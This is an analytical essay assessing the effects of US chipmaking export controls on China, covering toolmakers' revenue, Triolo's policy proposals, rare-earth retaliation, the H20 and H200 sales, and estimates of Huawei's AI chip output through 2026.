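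In October 2022 Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that the rules would reduce the company's 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. The following April, Lam said that a clarification from the government would let it make "a few hundred million dollars" of those sales after all, according to AllMind's *Q3 2023 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call* (2023). By then Lam had also cut about 1,400 jobs, which Archer blamed on the trade restrictions and a worldwide slump in equipment spending, as Yole Group reported. Lam expected memory makers to halve their spending in 2023, so the rules account for only part of the cuts.

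The table's figures for Lam's revenue from China are its total revenue multiplied by China's share. The figures for September 2022, the last quarter before the rules, come from TelecomLead's *Lam Research warns of $2.5 bn revenue hit from US export curbs*, those for March 2023 from the April call, and those for June 2024 from Lam Research (2024).

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
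|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $5.07 billion | 30% | $1.52 billion |
| March 2023 | $3.87 billion | 22% | $0.85 billion |
| June 2024 | $3.87 billion | 39% | $1.51 billion |

Lam's quarterly revenue from China fell by more than 40 percent, then returned almost exactly to its earlier level. Archer's original forecast may still have been accurate, because he was estimating the sales Lam would lose to the rules, and Lam could lose those while selling many more machines for making older chips. Counterpoint Research's *Lam Research June Quarter Revenue Rises 21% YoY on Strong DRAM Demand* (2024) attributed part of the recovery to Chinese spending on such machines. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), KLA had prepared to lose up to $900 million in 2023, then found that makers of older chips, including Chinese ones, were investing more than it expected. Both companies might have sold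 more without the rules, but these numbers do not fit the claim by several members of Congress, in an August 2024 letter that Triolo cited, that some toolmakers were in a "death spiral".

Allen thought the boom was most likely due to Chinese factories stockpiling before the next round of controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. If so, the toolmakers' good results in 2023 and 2024 partly reflected sales they would otherwise have made in later years.

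Some supporters of the controls were optimistic because the toolmakers' share prices were healthy. Triolo replied that share prices are a poor guide to long-term performance, which depends on whether a company can keep funding research. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the $130 billion estimate by Crosignani and colleagues, which is based on share prices and which he cited in the same article on the costs of the controls. Their findings on revenue and jobs support his argument better.

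American manufacturing also suffered in a way that a toolmaker's total sales do not show. Allen found that the three companies' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times exports of such equipment from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times by 2024. Companies were increasingly supplying China from factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia, originally in large part to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers had begun requiring American and other foreign toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains. This is related to Triolo's 2022 prediction that foreign suppliers would redesign their products to avoid American technology, though removing American staff is much easier than replacing American parts.

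### Would China have done it anyway?

Triolo wrote in his spring 2024 American Affairs article that the most important effect of the controls was to "massively incentivize" companies to remove American technology. He disagreed with those who traced this effort to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing announced in 2015. He argued that the plan's chip targets came from a side study, were wildly unrealistic and hardly amounted to a concerted policy. Chinese chip companies "largely ignored" the targets, he wrote, and "that changed in 2023".

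That date is too late. CSIS's Allen cited a report that YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. Triolo's own articles describe Huawei investing in chip suppliers and setting up a precision manufacturing company well before 2023. The 2015 roadmap had already called for Chinese toolmakers to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm production by 2025, and for China to build its own EUV machines by 2030.

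But YMTC's campaign also complicates Allen's argument. No significant US controls applied to the company in 2019. It acted because it feared them after Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips in April 2018, which Chinese leaders treated as a turning point. An industry insider told Triolo that SMIC's work on advanced transistors probably "would have gone nowhere if Huawei had not lost access to TSMC", which happened in 2020. So American controls do seem to have changed what Chinese companies did, but much of the change came before October 2022.

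Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, argues that Xi Jinping would pursue self-sufficiency regardless of US policy. Allen agrees that no American concession would make Beijing give up that goal. He compares chipmaking equipment to nuclear submarines. If Washington offered to sell submarines, he argues, China would buy as many as it could, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. This reasoning is convincing about the Chinese government's aims but less so about chip factories, which lose money if they buy worse machines. Triolo's argument was always mostly about the companies.

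Allen's research-spending data are the best check on whether the October 2022 rules sped up Chinese toolmakers' development work. Spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015 onwards, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggested that the loss of foreign help might have slowed the companies down, or that customers were stockpiling foreign machines instead, and he said he could not tell which from the data. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures and where Triolo thought much of the important work was happening.

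Allen also compared industries, noting that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without American export controls to provoke it. Within chips, Bernstein expected China to beat its 2025 targets for design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. China can make rapid progress without controls, but solar panels are much easier to make than lithography machines, so the comparison can't show how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have improved if their customers had been free to buy American tools.

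Crosignani and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of controls by comparing Chinese companies on Washington's lists with Chinese companies that were not listed. The listed companies lost American suppliers but gained enough Chinese ones that their total did not change significantly. Beijing's general push for self-sufficiency applied to both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Washington tends to list the companies that matter most to Beijing, and those may already have been under more pressure to buy Chinese. Counting suppliers also does not measure the quality of the replacements.

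The toolmakers' sales suggest something similar. In 2023, eight years after Beijing had set its targets, Chinese factories still bought around 85 to 90 percent of their equipment from foreign companies. Some of these purchases were stockpiling, and some machines had no Chinese alternative. But the factories where Triolo reported Naura replacing American machines were those, like YMTC, that could no longer buy them. A better test would compare how quickly Chinese machines spread at restricted and unrestricted factories, but the companies with that information had good reason to keep it secret.

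## Retaliation, renewed chip sales and China's chip output in 2025 and 2026

### Rare earths

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, missile guidance systems and chipmaking machines. China makes most of the world's supply, and American factories could not quickly replace it. On 9 October China extended the controls to some goods made abroad. It later suspended the extension as part of a trade truce but kept the April licensing requirement.

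In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay the Asia Society published in early 2026, Triolo called these measures a response to American chip controls. The timing only partly supports him. Beijing introduced the April licences two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods, and on the same day as its own retaliatory tariffs. The October measure fits his account better. It followed the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, a late September export control that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by a listed one. However, that rule was much newer than the October 2022 rules.

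Triolo is more convincing on why Beijing had a licensing system ready. He dated the work on it to 2022 and blamed the cumulative effect of American controls. Beijing had also retaliated much more clearly in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington announced new chip controls. Beijing probably built the system in response to the chip controls and used it in April in response to the tariffs.

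David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wants tighter controls on China. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) said the administration had shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. Triolo expected the rare-earth licences to constrain American policy for a decade. In a summer 2026 interview, AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, he added that chipmakers also need these materials, such as the yttrium that lines etching chambers. He said he spends his days helping companies with the licences. He therefore knows the problem well, but he also earns a living from it.

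In 2022 Triolo thought commentators paid too much attention to rare earths and suggested that Beijing might withhold cheap older chips instead. He underestimated rare earths, but Beijing did also withhold older chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China, and carmakers ran short of parts.

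### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules limited chips' computing power but not how quickly they could read memory. Inference, or running a finished AI model to answer users, depends heavily on memory speed. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece. The H20 was therefore well suited to inference, which was becoming a larger part of AI work. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the chip and should expect refusals.

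The administration reversed this decision in July. In September Beijing banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). Triolo thought Beijing had taken offense at American officials' talk of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip that Nvidia had not slowed down for China. The H200 belonged to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia first released in 2022 and had since replaced with Blackwell.

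A January 2026 rule capped H200 exports to China at half of sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated the cap at about 890,000 chips. The rule also required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing had told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, according to the newsletter AI Central. As of April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By the summer, Triolo said Beijing was letting about ten companies buy the H200, and he expected approval for perhaps 200,000 chips.

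Triolo concludes from this history that fixed thresholds go out of date. Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to meet a threshold, and the government then changed it. But the main problem with the H20 was that the government had measured the wrong thing. The regular reviews Triolo recommends might have revealed the mistake sooner, and would have led to a stricter rule.

### What Triolo proposed

In the Asia Society essay, Triolo argued that Washington had never kept its "yard" of restricted technologies small. Officials had treated chips, AI, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, and had added over a thousand Chinese companies to the Entity List since 2022. By mid-2026 the list was growing much more slowly, and Feith complained that the year's additions were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

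Triolo also objected that nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules, so their supporters could not say what security gain justified the losses. The complaint is reasonable, but he does not attempt such an analysis himself. He describes the losses at length and treats the benefits as unproven, partly because he sees no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. The controls were also meant to prevent future capabilities, so the lack of one today does not settle whether they improve security.

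Triolo's main proposal was to return to a sliding scale, with a standing panel of technical advisers and regular updates to the thresholds. He suggested defining cutting-edge chips as Nvidia's Rubin generation, planned for later in 2026, or its Feynman generation, planned for 2028. Taken literally, his definition would have stopped treating Blackwell as cutting-edge while it was still the best chip American companies could buy. That goes well beyond letting China have chips a generation or two old.

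Triolo wanted to move the definition of "advanced" manufacturing from 16/14 nm to 3 or 2 nm. He argued that Washington could hardly defend the old limit while selling China the H200, which TSMC makes with a 5 nm process. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a chip gives its buyer a fixed amount of computing power, while a chipmaking machine can produce more chips for years. For this reason, Feith thought equipment might be the most important thing to control. TSMC also uses EUV machines for its 5 nm process, and Triolo did not say whether China should be able to buy them.

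Triolo wanted to lift the memory controls and reconsider YMTC's place on the Entity List. He argued that AI data centres had created a worldwide memory shortage, and that the controls were keeping factories in China from expanding, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. For the two South Korean companies to expand there, Washington would have to let them install tools far beyond the limits it set for Chinese companies. He also thought the controls served no national security purpose and had helped Chinese toolmakers improve by shielding them from competition.

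That last claim is hard to accept. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of DRAM. The research group Epoch AI identified a shortage of this memory as the main limit on Huawei's production. In American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Triolo himself called the shortage one of the main constraints on Huawei's plans. CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making this memory in quantity, lost access to American equipment in January 2025. Lifting the DRAM controls would probably help Huawei make more AI chips. The case for lifting the controls on NAND, which does not supply data directly to the processor, is much stronger.

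### The case for denying even older chips

Triolo and ITIF thought that selling the H200 would keep Chinese customers away from Huawei and pay for American research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replied in December 2025 that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. It expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in addition to Huawei's chips, so American sales would add to China's total computing power, and said Beijing could also guarantee that Huawei had customers by telling companies what to buy.

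This argument is strong while chips are scarce, but if Nvidia posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing had little reason to turn away chips that its AI companies badly wanted. Feith suggested that some officials might be holding out for Blackwell, or that Chinese companies might already be getting better chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

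The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips China could buy mattered far more than which model of chip it could buy. The largest AI systems use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and companies need many more for research and serving customers. By that standard, a cap of 890,000 was a large concession, even for an older generation of chip.

### Triolo's production forecasts

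In spring 2024, Triolo wrote in American Affairs that he expected Chinese companies to build production lines largely free of Western equipment, first at 40 nm and then, "likely this year", at 28 nm. This did not happen at SMIC, at least. According to his later account, SMIC received its first Chinese lithography machine for 28 nm in summer 2025, about three years after the original target, and was still testing Chinese machines of this type in early 2026. Huawei may have had a small experimental line, since his sources said in 2024 that it had one.

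He had also reported that SMIC aimed to have an all-domestic 14 nm line by the end of 2024, though elsewhere in the same article he gave 2025 or 2026 as the likely date. In February 2026 he expected Huawei's own factories to struggle that year to reach commercial yields at 14 nm, even with some ASML machines. Later in 2026 the trade publication Electronics360 wrote that Chinese tools still had to be proven reliable in live production.

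His third forecast was closer to correct. He had predicted that Huawei would probably have a full range of "largely domestically produced" chips by 2025, especially if SMIC reached 5 nm. SMIC was making Huawei's phone, server and AI processors, but the AI chips relied heavily on foreign supplies. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei was still using up a stock of processor silicon that TSMC had made. Triolo distrusts SemiAnalysis, which he thinks has a stake in proving that the controls work. But he too thought TSMC might still be making Huawei's designs through third parties, and he wrote that Huawei was drawing on stockpiled South Korean memory. By early 2026, he had seen no clear evidence that SMIC was producing 5 nm chips in commercial volume.

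He was also too optimistic about EUV. In American Affairs in November 2024, he wrote that, at best, trial production would start in 2026 and high-volume production in 2027. By February 2026, his best case for 2027 was limited volumes, and he thought Huawei's plans were most consistent with having no production-ready EUV machine by 2030. Reuters had reported a Chinese prototype in December 2025, but it could only generate EUV light.

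Triolo's forecasts about the spread of Chinese tools were more accurate. In late 2025 officials began informally telling companies that at least half the tools in new factories should be Chinese, as he had predicted the year before. By his account, YMTC already had an all-domestic line for advanced NAND, so the first such success came in memory, which he considers easier to make than logic. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees with his broader point that the controls limited China's access in the short term but made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified.

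### How many AI chips China makes

Triolo estimated that SMIC had enough ASML machines to process roughly 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, and he thought China's total might approach 100,000 by the end of 2026. Huawei used to get most of this capacity but now competes for it with startups such as Biren and Moore Threads, and with Alibaba, Baidu and other large companies that design their own chips. Triolo heard in China that SMIC had promised wafers to one startup, then cut the startup's share when a bigger company offered more money. In the summer, he expected SMIC to perhaps double its advanced capacity within six months.

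Low yields waste much of this capacity. Triolo said in the interview that over 90 percent of SMIC's phone chips worked, but far fewer of its AI chips did. One reason is that larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 90 percent of small chips have none, then 53 percent (0.9⁶) of chips six times as large will have none. But in February Triolo cited reports that each wafer had room for about 60 Ascend chips and produced fewer than ten good ones, a yield of 15 percent at most. Size alone would explain this only if an Ascend chip were about 18 times as large as a phone chip, so either SMIC had other problems with these chips or one of the reports was wrong.

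The same article gives an upper bound of three million AI chips a year for China, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips each, which assumes a 50 percent yield. At nine good chips per wafer, the same wafers would produce only 900,000. But 100,000 wafers is less than two months of SMIC's estimated capacity, so three million is not really an upper bound, as Triolo partly acknowledged. Even at nine good chips per wafer, SMIC could make three million a year by using about 28,000 wafers a month, or 40 percent of its capacity. That would leave less capacity for phone chips, and Huawei would still need enough memory.

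Feith's comparison was much less favorable to Huawei. He told the Senate that the United States would produce about 6.89 million "B300-equivalent" chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the US figure. The B300 is a top Blackwell chip, and the unit converts weaker chips into the number of B300s that would supply the same computing power.

These figures are forecasts that Feith took from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published the previous October. "US production" is a loose term, because TSMC makes most of these American-designed chips in Taiwan. The Chinese figure leaves out every Chinese designer except Huawei, along with any chips that China imports, smuggles or rents abroad. The comparison also depends on how chips are converted to a common measure. In December IFP estimated that the United States would have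 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips for calculations with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

Other estimates still show a very large gap. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips that year, which it considered very generous, and still estimated Huawei's computing power at only 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the same rate, Triolo's three million chips would be about 6 percent. Huawei can make a great many chips and still supply little computing power by American standards, which is how the American Enterprise Institute's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* could describe it as close to making advanced AI chips "by the millions".

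Triolo argues that comparing single chips is misleading because Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds of them. This is a good reply to such comparisons, but linking chips does not increase the number that SMIC can make. In the interview he accepted that "of course it worked" if the question was whether the controls had stopped China from making chips as good as Nvidia's.

### AI models are a different matter

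Triolo said that Chinese AI models were only a few months behind the best American ones, and he doubted that such a gap mattered. His example was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. He thought it was not quite as good as Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, but said it matched Fable on some benchmarks. If he is right about the gap, and the controls were mainly meant to keep Chinese models far behind, they have not done so.

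But the quality of Chinese models is weak evidence that Chinese chips are good. Zhipu and China Telecom said in January 2026 that they had trained advanced models entirely on Huawei hardware, but many Chinese companies still used Nvidia chips, including ones they rented in Japan and Southeast Asia. According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is their biggest constraint. Chinese companies may have kept up partly because they could get around the controls.

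### Policy in 2026

By June 2026 Washington had closed only part of that route. The Biden administration had restricted remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration undid the restrictions. A related gap in the rules apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell chips outright, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence. Feith told the Senate in June that renting chips through the cloud remained unaddressed. He urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power rented by foreign adversaries.

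The administration was willing to license direct sales of the H200 to China but not Blackwell, which is close to the sliding scale Triolo wanted. Supporters of the controls, however, wanted tighter restrictions on equipment. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, published in June, called for a presumption of denial for exports of advanced DUV machines to all of China, and for limits on servicing those already there. SMIC has relied on ASML machines of this kind to keep producing 7 nm chips, so losing the engineers who maintain them could hurt it more than losing its American engineers did in 2022.
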